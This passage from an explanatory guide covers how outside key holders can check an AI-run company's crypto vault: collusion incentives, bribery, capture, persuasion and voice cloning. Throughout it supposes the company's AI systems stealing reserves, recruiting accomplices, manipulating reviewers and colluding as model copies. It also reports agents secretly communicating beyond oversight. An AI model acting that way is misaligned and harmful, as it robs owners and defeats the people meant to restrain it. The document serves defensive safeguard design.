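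Sharing a supplier with another outside key holder is usually less serious, because the supplier isn't the party the keys are supposed to restrain. It is still worth avoiding. If the custody firm and the law firm rent servers from the same cloud provider, a dishonest employee at the provider might reach both firms' keys, and an outage could stop both firms from signing.

### Key holders who use the same AI model

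Outside holders will probably use AI models to review requests, since a model can read a long file in seconds. If several of them use the same model, they may all make the same mistake.

If five outsiders each wrongly approve 5% of bad requests, and their errors are independent, a bad request gets the three approvals it needs only 0.12% of the time, as calculated earlier. If all five rely on copies of one model that always make the same mistakes, it gets them 5% of the time, about 43 times as often. With real copies, the rate would be in between, because each holder would give the model different instructions and perhaps different documents.

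Even the 5% figure holds only if bad requests arrive more or less at random. If the company's own AI systems ran on the same model as the outsiders' reviewers, a dishonest company could privately try a hundred versions of a request's explanation on its own copy and send the one that the copy approved most readily. The reviewers might then approve nearly every bad request that reached them, even though each had done well on ordinary tests.

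Using models from different developers should reduce the overlap, though models trained on much of the same text may still share some blind spots. The outsiders can be more independent if they check different evidence, for example by calling the supplier. At least some of the holders should also be able to work without a model, because an outage at one AI company could otherwise stop every payment or tempt the holders to approve requests without review.

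### How can an auditor test independence?

QuillAudits concedes that its own tool would not have detected the shared laptop at Humanity Protocol, since the blockchain doesn't record where keys are kept. An auditor has to examine the holders as well as the wallet:

1. List what each key depends on. This includes the device and its location, the people who administer it, the software and whoever can update it, the login and cloud accounts, the backups, the source of payment requests, and any AI model. For each item, ask how many keys somebody could use if they controlled it. If the company controls k keys, no item should reach t − k outside keys. For a 3-of-5 vault in which the company holds none, the limit is two keys per item. In the company vault, where t − k is one, even a single outsider's laptop fails the test, which is another reason for the company to give up its keys.

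2. Disconnect the company. The auditor shuts off its network, accounts and AI systems for an hour and asks each outsider to sign a harmless test message. An outsider who can't sign depends on the company. Nobody at Multichain could have passed a similar test without the chief executive's account.

3. Visit the holders at the same time. One person at each site gives the holder a new random message to sign on the device in front of them. Keys that are all on one laptop can't pass, although a visit can't rule out copies somewhere else.

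4. Look for old permissions. The auditor asks former administrators and service providers to try their access, and checks that it fails. Ronin's leftover permission would have turned up this way. On Ethereum, anyone can also look up whether an account has a standing delegation.

5. Send flawed requests. Over a year, the auditor might send two holders the same 100 bad requests, set up so that no money can move. If each wrongly approves ten, and their mistakes are independent, they should both approve about one of the same requests. If they both approve eight, something is misleading them together. It might be a shared model, a shared screen, or a kind of request that is hard for everyone, and the auditor should find out which.

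The holders shouldn't know when these tests are coming, unless a visit makes that unavoidable, and the company shouldn't choose the auditor's requests. The auditor should also repeat the tests after any change of software, staff or supplier, because a key can lose its independence, as Ronin's fifth key did during a busy month in 2021.

Failing one test is good evidence that keys depend on each other, but passing every test is weaker evidence that they don't. An auditor who visited Chainflip's validators in October 2026 might have found separate operators with their own machines and no sign of trouble. The list of software would have shown the same networking library on many of the machines, but apparently nobody at Chainflip knew it had a flaw. An auditor should therefore report any software that runs on enough machines to make a quorum, even if it has no known problems.

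## What stops key holders from colluding, and can collusion be traced?

Collusion is an agreement among enough key holders to authorize a transfer that the rules or the owners forbid. Key holders who pass every test of independence can still collude. Under a 3-of-5 rule it takes three of them, and they don't have to defeat the vault's security, because it is designed to accept the approval of any three holders.

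The key holders' honesty, their distrust of each other, and what they stand to lose prevent collusion. If the custody firm, the law firm and the owners' representative sent the reserves to an account they secretly shared, the blockchain would check their signatures as it would for any other payment. Threshold signing wouldn't stop them either. Porechna describes the threshold as "an assumption about member independence that no authorization cryptography replaces".

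### When does collusion pay?

Suppose the vault holds $100 million and a thief offers three holders $5 million each. The bribes cost $15 million, leaving the thief $85 million. The thief could raise the offer to $33 million each and still make a profit.

A holder who cares only about money compares the bribe with the expected loss from taking it. Let p be the chance that the holder is caught and punished, F the penalty, and r the future income the holder gives up. (A custody firm earns no more fees from an empty vault, whether or not anyone catches it.) Collusion doesn't pay for a particular quorum if

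(p₁·F₁ + r₁) + (p₂·F₂ + r₂) + (p₃·F₃ + r₃) > G

where G is the most that the quorum can take. If the left side is smaller than G, some division of the money leaves the briber and all three holders better off.

The condition has to hold for every possible quorum, because a briber will look for the cheapest one. Suppose the five holders' expected losses are $60 million, $50 million, $45 million, $20 million and $10 million. The cheapest three would lose $75 million in total. Multiplying the average loss of $37 million by three gives $111 million, which overstates the protection. Under a 4-of-5 rule the cheapest four would lose $125 million, so a higher threshold helps more against bribery than against a flaw that all the holders share.

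The penalties have to be very large. If each holder would give up $1 million in future income, the penalty for each of the three must exceed:

| Chance of being caught and punished | If a quorum can take $100 million | If it can take $20 million | If it can take $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $32 million | $5.7 million | $0.7 million |
| 50% | $65 million | $11 million | $1.3 million |
| 5% | $647 million | $113 million | $13 million |

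Few law firms could pay $65 million, so it is usually more practical to limit what a quorum can take before somebody stops it. The limit has to bind the quorum itself, because a limit that three holders can remove in the same minute doesn't reduce G.

These figures assume that the thief starts with no keys. In the company vault, the company holds two, so AI systems trying to take the reserves for themselves would need only one accomplice. After paying a $5 million bribe, they would keep $95 million. If the AI systems have nothing to lose, the outsider's expected loss must exceed $100 million to deter the theft. At a 50% chance of punishment, that means a penalty of $198 million.

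One way to make penalties collectible is to have each holder post a bond in advance. *SoK* analyzes this for payments held in escrow, where a committee drawn at random from bonded members decides whether to release the money. Each bond b must exceed g/(t·q), where g is the gain from a wrongful release and q is the chance that the members who approve it lose their bonds. For the vault, with q at 50%, each bond must exceed $67 million, slightly more than the figure in the table because the formula leaves out future income. The random draw also makes it harder to know in advance whom to bribe.

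The owners have to keep the bonds where the colluders can't reach them. *Too Late to Slash* (2026) studies blockchains that automatically confiscate the deposits of dishonest participants, and warns that a large enough coalition can block the confiscation and withdraw its deposits. It concludes that outside authority may then be the only effective remedy. If the company vault's key holders kept their bonds in the vault, three colluders would take the bonds along with the reserves. A bank or court should hold the bonds instead, for longer than it would take to discover a theft.

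The condition is pessimistic, since many people would refuse a bribe of any size. Suppose each holder independently has a 30% chance of accepting a bribe and would otherwise report the offer. The chance that three holders all accept is 2.7%, compared with 30% if the company requires only one holder's approval. Each additional accomplice could also reveal the scheme.

### Who approved the transfer?

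Owners can make punishment more likely by ensuring they can identify who signed. An accountable threshold signature identifies the holders who produced it, while a private one hides both their names and the threshold. Multisignature wallets are accountable, and FROST signatures are private. Boneh and Komlo (2022), in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, give the example of a bank transfer that three of five executives must approve. If the transfer is fraudulent, an accountable signature shows which three approved it.

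An organization may have good reasons to hide this from the public, since a thief could use it to choose targets. Boneh and Komlo therefore propose a signature that looks private to everyone except a designated tracer. In outline:

1. The signers produce an accountable signature.
2. A combiner, which collects their contributions, encrypts that signature so that only the tracer can decrypt it.
3. The combiner adds a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted data contains a valid signature from enough holders.
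4. Anyone can check the proof. If a transfer looks fraudulent, the tracer decrypts the signature and learns who took part.

The scheme also prevents a group of signers from framing others, even if the group has the combiner's secret key. However, its signatures are large. With five holders, Boneh and Komlo's simpler version needs 9 curve points and 15 numbers, whereas three separate Schnorr signatures need three of each. The scheme also doesn't work with ordinary blockchain accounts, because the blockchain has to be able to check the proof.

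Boneh and Komlo suggest that the organization itself could keep the tracing key. That would be a mistake in an AI-run company, whose systems could use the key to learn which outsiders approve most readily, and could delete it after a theft. An outside auditor could keep the key instead, or several parties could share it. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability via Secretly Designated Witnesses* notes that the original design does not restrain the tracer, and adds witnesses to the tracing.

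Knowing who signed doesn't prove that they colluded. The public record at Bybit identified three keys, but the executives who used them had been tricked. A corrupt law firm could claim that it was tricked too. To make this excuse harder, the owners can require each holder to record, before signing, what it checked and whom it called. A colluder would then have to invent a phone call, and the supplier could deny receiving it.

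### Tracing holders who sell their shares

A key holder could also sell a key share and take no further part. *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) describes a hypothetical advertisement that offers each holder $100 for a share and promises that nobody will be able to prove the sale in court.

With ordinary Shamir shares, the promise is believable. The seller can remove anything identifying from the share, and the buyer can accept this disguised version. Even an undisguised share is weak evidence against its holder if a dealer created the shares, because the dealer knows them all and could have leaked this one to frame the holder.

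Goyal, Song and Srinivasan give each share two parts. One part is known only to the holder, so a dishonest dealer can't fabricate evidence against an honest holder. The other depends on a secret that only the dealer knows, which helps the dealer identify a holder who sells a share. A tracing procedure then produces a name and evidence that a judge can check.

The tracing method works only if the tracer obtains what the sellers handed over. This could happen if the buyer was secretly working for the owner, resold the material or was arrested. The method also doesn't cover holders who use their shares in a joint computation instead of handing anything over. The construction needs a threshold of at least four, so it wouldn't suit a 3-of-5 vault.

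*Traceable Secret Sharing* (Boneh, Partap and Rotem, 2024) describes a way to identify key holders who collude. In its model, fewer than t holders, where t is the number of shares needed to recover the secret, put their shares into a "reconstruction box", a program that reveals the secret to anyone who supplies the missing shares. An investigator who can run the box can identify its makers without seeing how it works inside. The shares are only twice as large as the secret, and one version uses Shamir's scheme.

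The small example used earlier to explain Shamir's scheme shows why this is possible. Suppose two of the five holders sell a box to someone who has share 3. To calculate the secret, the box multiplies share 3 by a number that depends on which two other shares it contains. An investigator can run the box with share 3, run it again with that share increased by 1, and subtract the first answer from the second. The difference, modulo 17, is:

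| Shares in the box | Difference between the answers |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 15 |
| 1 and 5 | 3 |
| 2 and 4 | 9 |
| 2 and 5 | 12 |
| 4 and 5 | 10 |

Every pair gives a different result, so the investigator can tell who made the box. Real schemes also have to produce evidence that would convince a judge.

The trick fails if the box refuses to process an altered share. *TSS-PV* (Luong, Park and colleagues, 2025) explains that a box can do this when published information lets it check shares. That information protects holders against a dishonest dealer, so this protection conflicts with the ability to trace colluders. The paper proposes a scheme meant to provide both.

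*Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) shows that it is easy to build boxes that defeat the tracing guarantees of all earlier schemes, and offers stronger ones. *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Farràs and Guiot, 2026) proves an impossibility result for boxes that remember earlier queries. Such a box could detect, for example, that someone had entered nearly the same share twice. Tracing is still a useful deterrent, but it may not identify every seller.

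Tracing is even less useful against the company in the vault, which already has two shares. It could buy a third from the custody firm and use all three on its own servers, where no investigator would see them. Once t holders pool their shares, they have the whole key and no reason to sell a box. Tracing would help most if the owners hired investigators to pose as buyers from time to time, because a holder tempted to sell could never be sure who was buying.

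### Rewarding a colluder who confesses

If t holders secretly pool their shares, the owner normally has no way to find out. *Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme in which at least one of the colluders can always prove the collusion. A smart contract can then confiscate the others' deposits.

Recovering the secret in this scheme takes an enormous number of hash calculations. One computer can do them quickly, but Dziembowski and colleagues assume that a group can't do them fast enough inside a joint computation that hides everyone's share. So one member of the group has to do the calculations alone, and can use the result as evidence against the others. An honest holder can't be framed, even by a dealer working with all the other holders.

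The method suits secrets that the holders will reveal later anyway, such as sealed bids in an auction. It doesn't apply directly to a vault, because colluding key holders can sign a forbidden payment through the normal signing procedure without recovering the key.

The owners can still reward confession by contract, for example by promising $10 million to the first holder who brings evidence of a plot before any money moves. A holder who had been offered a $5 million bribe would do better to report it. The thief could offer more than the reward, but would then have to trust three people not to take both the bribe and the reward. The reward works only if the holders have separate interests. Dziembowski and colleagues acknowledge that their own scheme is impossible if one party controls t holders, since that party has nobody to betray.

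### Renting out a key

Bribing a key holder normally requires trust, because whoever pays or signs first may get nothing in return. Trusted hardware can remove this obstacle. A program in an enclave can hold the key, let the briber use it only as agreed, and release the payment only if the briber gets the signature. Both sides can check the program without learning who the other is.

Researchers first worried about this in voting. In a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, members usually vote with tokens on how to spend a shared treasury, and programs on a blockchain carry out the result. A "Dark DAO" is a hidden group that buys such votes. Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues built the first working prototype (*DAO Decentralization*, 2023), using Intel's enclaves to keep the buyers and sellers secret. They considered Dark DAOs a realistic future threat, but not a current one, because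 a few large token holders controlled most real DAOs.

They also prove that the risk of systematic bribery rises as a DAO becomes more decentralized. The same reasoning applies to key holders. Suppose a vault holding $100 million has a 51-of-100 rule, and each holder would expect to lose $500,000 by colluding. A quorum would expect to lose $25.5 million in total, so bribing them could be profitable. Under a 3-of-5 rule with holders who would each expect to lose $40 million, the total is $120 million, more than the vault holds. The larger group is normally protected because it is much harder to approach 51 people quietly than three, but an anonymous market could automate the approaches.

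*Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega et al., 2024) extends the idea from votes to keys and the assets they control. Its wallet platform shows that the holder of a key may not be the only person who controls it. One risk it lists is that a signer of a multisignature wallet could sell access to their key, which could lead to coordinated theft.

Colluders may not need payments to find each other. *Too Late to Slash* describes a mechanism that transfers no money but lets blockchain participants who are already willing to cheat discover that enough others are willing too, before any of them risks punishment.

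If secrecy reduces the chance of punishment from 50% to 5%, the penalty needed to protect $100 million rises from $65 million to $647 million per holder, as the table of penalties shows. But when a holder rents out its key, the enclave hides only the bargain and the customer. A multisignature wallet still shows whose key approved the theft, so the owners can make each holder liable for any use of its key unless the holder can show that the key was stolen. With private threshold signatures, the owners may not know whose keys were used.

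### Proving complete knowledge of a key

*Complete Knowledge* (Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, 2023) offers a partial answer to rented keys. Ordinary proofs that someone "knows" a key show only that the person can get it to sign. The key might be in an enclave that allows some uses and forbids others. A complete-knowledge proof shows that the person has the key itself and can use it without restriction. Kelkar and colleagues have built a working prototype.

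Requiring key holders to prove complete knowledge of their keys makes it harder to buy votes, because a buyer needs to be sure that the seller can't use the key to vote the other way. But a thief who wants to empty a vault needs only one signature from each of three holders, whatever else they can do with their keys. A law firm could also prove complete knowledge of its key and put a copy in a rented enclave the next day.

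The proof also conflicts with good security practice, because a holder who keeps its key in a properly configured hardware security module can't extract it and so can't prove complete knowledge. For the company vault, the module's protection against theft probably matters more than the proof. The owners could instead ask the holder to show, through attestation or an inspection, that the key was created inside the module and that nobody can export it. They would also need to check who can request signatures, because a holder could rent out that access without copying the key.

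### What changes when key holders are AI agents?

An outside firm might let an AI agent operate its key, to save money or to answer requests at night. If several firms use copies of the same model, the copies may all approve a forbidden transfer without exchanging a message. Each copy might understand exactly what the transfer does and approve it deliberately, unlike in a shared mistake. Suppose the company's AI systems argue that the owners are about to waste the reserves and that moving the money would do more good. An argument that persuades one copy will probably persuade the others.

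Key holders that are copies of the same AI model might collude without the meetings, messages and payments that investigators look for in human collusion. They would also have less reason to distrust each other, because a copy can predict the others' choice from its own, while a human accomplice has to wonder whether the others will confess first. Offering a reward for confessing could therefore fail, even if the holders' employers are rivals.

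*DAO Decentralization* suggests a way to count such holders. Austgen and colleagues group voters who prefer the same outcomes and count each group as one voter, rather than counting accounts. They didn't study AI models, and two copies of a model with different instructions may well disagree. But if one model controls three of the vault's five keys, it is prudent to assume that one decision could move the money.

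Keeping AI agents from communicating with each other is also hard. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that some had risked failing their own tasks to help the group.

Penalties may not deter an AI agent either. It normally has no savings to lose and no career to protect, and a court can't imprison it. Fining its operator affects the agent's decision only if the agent cares about the operator's losses. Even an agent with its own income can have little to lose. *SoK* points out that a newly created identity has almost no future earnings at stake, so the cost of corrupting it doesn't grow with the amount it controls.

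The owners can make a person or an established firm answerable for each key, with a bond and a duty to supervise any agent that uses it. That gives the person or firm a reason to choose the agent carefully and stop it from signing large transfers on its own, but it doesn't make the risk of being caught deter the agent itself.

The owners should also apply the auditor's limit on shared dependencies to the models that operate keys. For example, if the company's AI systems already operate two of the vault's five keys, no outside key holder should let the same model operate a third.

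One advantage of AI agents over human key holders is that owners can test them far more thoroughly. Before an agent gets a key, an auditor can offer it thousands of simulated bribes and arguments for breaking the rules, varying the amounts and excuses. An agent that accepts even a few should not get the key. Refusing them all earns an agent somewhat more trust, but it may have recognized the offers as tests. For the largest transfers, at least one required approval should therefore come from a person who has read the request and can refuse it.

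## How can an organization gain influence over its own key holders?

A key holder who refuses every bribe can still stop being a check on the organization. A key holder is captured when they lose their independence to the organization they are meant to check, whether or not the two have an agreement. Unlike a colluder, a captured holder may break no rules and may sincerely believe that every approval was right.

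Suppose the law firm has held its key for three years. The company chose the firm, pays its fees, sends it other legal work and answers its questions within seconds. The firm has approved 1,100 requests and refused none. No single approval looks wrong, and the firm has no plot to reveal, so a reward for exposing one wouldn't help.

Since the company needs only one outsider's signature, it can pick whichever outsider is easiest to influence. If the law firm phones suppliers and the custody firm doesn't, the company can send all its requests to the custody firm. The owners can make this harder by having someone outside the company randomly choose which outsider reviews each large payment. The other two outsiders would agree not to sign without the reviewer's approval.

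### Choosing and paying the checker

The best evidence on this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that they chose and paid themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half, picked at random, moved to a new system with four changes:

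1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory couldn't dismiss that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee.
3. An independent agency repeated 20% of the auditor's measurements without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. According to Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when 59% actually did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people. Gujarat adopted the reform in 2015.

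The researchers tested the four changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. A law firm with a reputation to protect might also resist pressure better than a small audit firm. But the old system already had safeguards that sound strong. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for inaccurate reports, and could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. The three-year limit did little when the factory could choose the next auditor.

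A low fee can also be a sign that the work isn't being done. Factories in the old system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements. A company's owners can make the same comparison. If checking 400 supplier invoices takes roughly 33 hours a month and a law firm agrees to do it for $2,000, or about $60 an hour, the owners should suspect that nobody there reads the invoices.

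An organization's other business with a key holder can matter more than the fee for holding the key. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and one paid by investors. Their ratings differed more when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake. If the AI-run company gives the law firm $1 million of ordinary legal work a year, the firm could lose that income by refusing a payment. The owners can forbid the firm to do other work for the company, much as US law restricts what auditors may sell to the companies they audit. They can also put several years of fees into an account that the company doesn't control, and pay the firm the same amount whether it approves or refuses payments.

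### Information and habit

Gujarat's pollution regulator had real power over the factories. In the year before the experiment, it had temporarily cut off water or electricity to almost 10% of them. But its information came partly from auditors whom the factories paid. The regulator considered the auditors' reports unreliable, and its staff reviewed them mostly as a formality.

An AI-run company could weaken a key holder in the same way without falsifying any particular request. If the law firm learns everything about the business from the company, it also learns from the company what a normal payment looks like. After a year, a $3 million payment to a new supplier may seem ordinary because the company has spent months describing such payments as part of its plan. To help it notice when that description is wrong, the firm should regularly contact suppliers, customers and the bank directly,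 including when it has no request to check.

The owners can also copy Gujarat's surprise checks by having another firm repeat the law firm's work on one approved payment in five. If a second check always exposes a mistake, the chance of catching at least one wrong approval is 67% after five wrong approvals and 89% after ten. This works against a gradual decline in care, but it comes too late if the first wrong approval lets someone take all the assets.

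Key holders can also start approving requests out of habit because they receive so many. Hypernative's *How Custodians Secure MPC and Multisig Wallets Against Insider Threats* (2026) describes a fund that makes about 300 transactions a day, or one every 96 seconds over an eight-hour day. Another fund cut its manual reviews by 99% by automatically approving transactions in which software detected no risk and sending the riskiest to senior staff. Hypernative sells this software, so its figures deserve some caution, but reviewers who see three requests a day can give each one more attention than reviewers who see 300.

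The company shouldn't decide which payments count as routine, because it could label its most questionable requests routine to keep them from the outside reviewers. It could also tire the reviewers out by splitting its spending into hundreds of honest requests. The owners can limit how many requests the company may send and have the reviewers refuse any beyond that limit.

### Building personal trust

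Drift's attackers spent months befriending its staff before they asked for a signature. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia do this on a large scale in romance-baiting scams, in which workers befriend or romance victims by text message before persuading them to invest in a fake business. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders, many of them trafficked and forced to do this work. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found victims and won their trust, following scripts and playbooks. Managers took over when it was time to ask for money.

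A key holder's relationship with the company is usually more honest than this, but it can still affect the holder's judgment. After two years of friendly conversations, a lawyer may feel that asking for proof of a payment would be an insult. One remedy is to have one lawyer deal with the company and prepare a written file, while a colleague who never talks to the company decides whether to sign. If the colleague also contacts the supplier, the decision depends less on the first lawyer's trust.

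### Threats and violence

In January 2025 kidnappers seized David Balland, a co-founder of Ledger. French commandos rescued him two days later, according to Fortune (2025). The crypto industry calls such crimes "wrench attacks", because a criminal can get around cryptography by threatening someone with a wrench. The security firm CertiK verified 72 of them worldwide in 2025, 75% more than in 2024, according to its *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report*. The Record's *'Wrench' attacks against crypto holders appear to be on the rise* (2026) reports that CertiK counted 52 in the first half of 2026, up from 39 in the same period of 2025.

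Chainalysis, a firm that traces crypto payments, counts more than $30 million stolen in violent attacks in the first half of 2026 and $58 million in all of 2025, as reported in The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026). CertiK counts $124 million for the same half-year, but that includes money that may have been frozen before the criminals could use it. Both firms expect that many victims never report an attack. Chainalysis also found that the share of attempts that led to a payment fell from 49% in 2025 to 26% in early 2026.

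An attacker who threatens one person gets only one signature, but the company needs only one from outside. An AI system can't break into a lawyer's house, but it might hire somebody who can. Threats to sue the law firm over a delayed payment or publish its embarrassing emails seem more likely. In 25% to 30% of the physical attacks in early 2026, the criminals targeted relatives or acquaintances, so protecting only the signer isn't enough.

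The law firm can require two employees in different offices to approve each use of its key. It can also withhold their names and home addresses from the company but give their names to the owners, who may need to hold someone responsible. Chainalysis considers a data leak the most likely cause of the recent attacks in France, where a tax official allegedly sold files on wealthy crypto holders, including their addresses.

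### The Oasis court order

Someone can also gain control of a quorum legally. In February 2022 a hacker stole 120,000 tokens, worth more than $320 million, from Wormhole, a service for moving assets between blockchains. The hacker later put much of the money into a vault managed through Oasis, an application run by a British company. Any four of the 12 keys to a multisignature wallet were enough to change the application's code.

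On 21 February 2023 Oasis received an order from the High Court of England and Wales to take all necessary steps to recover the assets, as its statement in ForkLog's *Oasis platform confiscates assets tied to Wormhole hack* (2023) explains. A few days earlier, security researchers had told Oasis about a flaw in how its multisignature wallet controlled the application. Blockworks' *Wormhole Counter-exploit Forces Scrutiny of Multisigs in DeFi* describes what happened next:

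1. Oasis added an authorized third party, believed to be the trading firm Jump Crypto, to the multisignature wallet.
2. The third party used the wallet to replace part of the application's code.
3. The new code moved the assets out of the hacker's vault without the hacker's key.

Kobre & Kim (2024), the law firm that sought the order, puts the amount seized at about 90% of the stolen assets. A New York court ruled in March 2024 that the firm's client, a company that had replaced Wormhole's missing tokens with its own, was entitled to the money. The English court enforced that ruling, and the client received tokens worth more than $400 million on 19 July 2024.

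In this case, the holders' power served a lawful purpose and returned stolen money. But Oasis had said that this power existed only to protect users from attacks, and a court used it to take assets from a user's vault. Because a judge can order key holders to do anything their keys allow, owners assessing a group of holders should ask what the group is able to do, regardless of what it promises.

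Putting the holders in different countries makes it harder for one court to compel a quorum. For the company vault, the owners should choose outsiders who are all based outside the company's country. Otherwise a court there could order the company to use its two keys and the local outsider to use the third. But a victim of theft would also find it harder to get a lawful order enforced. The owners should prefer countries whose courts they would trust with the money.

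The company could also go to court itself. If its contract with the law firm says that the firm "shall approve all proper payments", the company can sue whenever the firm refuses a payment. The contract should instead protect the firm when it refuses in good faith, and the owners should set aside money for the firm's legal costs.

### How persuasive is AI?

Persuading a key holder used to take a skilled person's time. An AI-run company could write to every outside key holder all day, remember each reply and try another argument whenever one failed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

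In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation that usually lasted about 14 minutes. They didn't know whether their partner was a human or an AI. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Compared with a conversation about something else, the persuaders changed people's ratings by these averages:

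| Persuader | Change towards the persuader's position |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 10 points |
| AI without those limits | About 13 points |

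In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it gave. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 factual claims per conversation. People could barely tell which claims were false, and false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

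The owners could therefore add an inexpensive safeguard by requiring the company to make each request on a one-page form and forbidding it to send the key holders anything else about the payment unless they ask. The form wouldn't replace a call to the supplier, because even the limited AI shifted people's views by about 10 points.

Waiting might also help, but it isn't clear how long a key holder would need to wait. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't measure the effect after a day or a week, and those measurements would be more useful to someone deciding when to sign a payment.

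In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion on questions with right and wrong answers. Their main experiment had 1,242 participants. Some took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers, while a persuader tried to steer them toward particular answers. Human persuaders earned money for succeeding. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 45.7% of the time if the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from 2024, and 35.4% of the time if the persuader was human.

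The quiz resembles a key holder's decision more closely than a political opinion does, since participants could lose money by believing the persuader. But they weren't allowed to search the web, so they were in the position of a key holder who relies only on what the company says, not one who calls the supplier.

The AI argued for the wrong answer about half the time, and it became less persuasive as the quiz went on, probably because people noticed that it was unreliable. An AI-run company could send the law firm 200 honest requests before a misleading one, so the firm would have no such warning.

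Gressel and colleagues studied a longer relationship, in which 22 people texted for a week with two partners they believed were human. One was an AI. Participants reported more trust in the AI. When each partner asked them at the end to install a harmless app, 46% (about ten people) did so for the AI and 18% (about four) for the human. The sample is too small for the exact percentages to mean much. Most participants came from a university, and the human partners had only six hours of training.

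### Would trained key holders resist?

None of these experiments tested key holders, and possibly no study has. A lawyer who could be sued for a careless approval has a stronger reason to check than someone deciding what to do with £1. The lawyer can also take a day, ask a colleague and demand documents. The participants were mostly talking to strangers about matters for which they had no professional responsibility.

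But some differences make the key holder's position worse. The company can study the same lawyer for years, while most of the conversations in the experiments lasted minutes. The AI models in the two 2025 studies are also much weaker than those available now. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, knowing the subject gave people only modest protection. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less.

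Even a small effect would matter in the company vault. Suppose persuasion raises each outsider's chance of wrongly approving a bad payment from 5% to 10%. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of the three approves it rises from 14% to 27%. If the company held no keys and needed approval from three of five outsiders, the chance would rise from 0.12% to 0.86%. The real figures could be higher, because the same AI would talk to all of them and could reuse an argument that worked on the first.

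### Can key holders recognize a fake voice?

The company might also imitate someone the law firm trusts. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) recounts a 2019 case in which fraudsters used a fake voice to pose as the chief executive of a German company and persuaded the head of its UK subsidiary to transfer $243,000. An AI-run company may have recordings of many calls with the owners' representative. It could use them to phone the law firm in that person's voice and say the owners have already approved a payment.

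Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used a commercial service to copy 220 people's voices and tested the copies on 604 listeners. One group heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a copy of that voice, these listeners said yes about 80% of the time. The other group judged whether single clips were real, and recognized the copies as AI about 60% of the time.

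Listeners who know a person well may be better at spotting a clone of that person's voice. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* notes that people remember the voices of friends and partners in detail, but the listeners in its study heard strangers. A lawyer who talks to the owners' representative twice a year probably doesn't know that voice well enough to benefit.

Listeners are also becoming more suspicious of real speech. Müller (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people and compared them with results from 2021. Accuracy on fake speech hardly changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. So if the custody firm phones the law firm to warn it about a theft, the law firm might mistake the genuine call for a fake and ignore it.

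Written messages are no safer. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated ordinary targeted scam emails as more suspicious than harmless emails, but on average they rated AI-written scam emails as slightly less suspicious than harmless ones.

A law firm that receives an unexpected instruction should therefore hang up and call back on a number it already has. Key holders, unlike most people, already know how to use digital signatures, so each can also have a second key, separate from its vault key, for signing messages to the others. Someone faking a holder's voice can't produce that signature, though a holder could still be threatened into signing.

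### Appointment, terms and a duty to refuse

Appointment by the owners is better than appointment by the company, but the owners may depend on the company too. If the company's AI systems list the candidates and describe their merits, they can influence the owners' choice. The owners could ask a court or professional body to nominate candidates, or draw a name from a list of qualified firms, as the researchers did in Gujarat. A court appointment will probably be slower and more expensive, and makes most sense when the owners are many or hard to reach.

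Suppose each of the three outsiders serves one three-year term, and the owners replace one outsider each year. The company can't dismiss anyone for refusing a payment, and no holder has to please it to win another term. But a newcomer knows little about the business and may rely on the company for background, so the departing holder should brief the newcomer directly. If the vault uses threshold signing, every replacement means creating a new key and moving the assets, which is a good reason not to make the terms much shorter.

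The contract should also give each outsider a duty to refuse. A law firm with only a right to refuse has to decide each time whether a doubtful payment is worth an argument with the company. Under a duty, the firm must refuse if it hasn't confirmed the payment's purpose with someone outside the company, or if the company asks it to skip a check. Silence should count as refusal, so the company gains nothing by sending an urgent request while the lawyers are asleep.

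### Holders who abuse a veto

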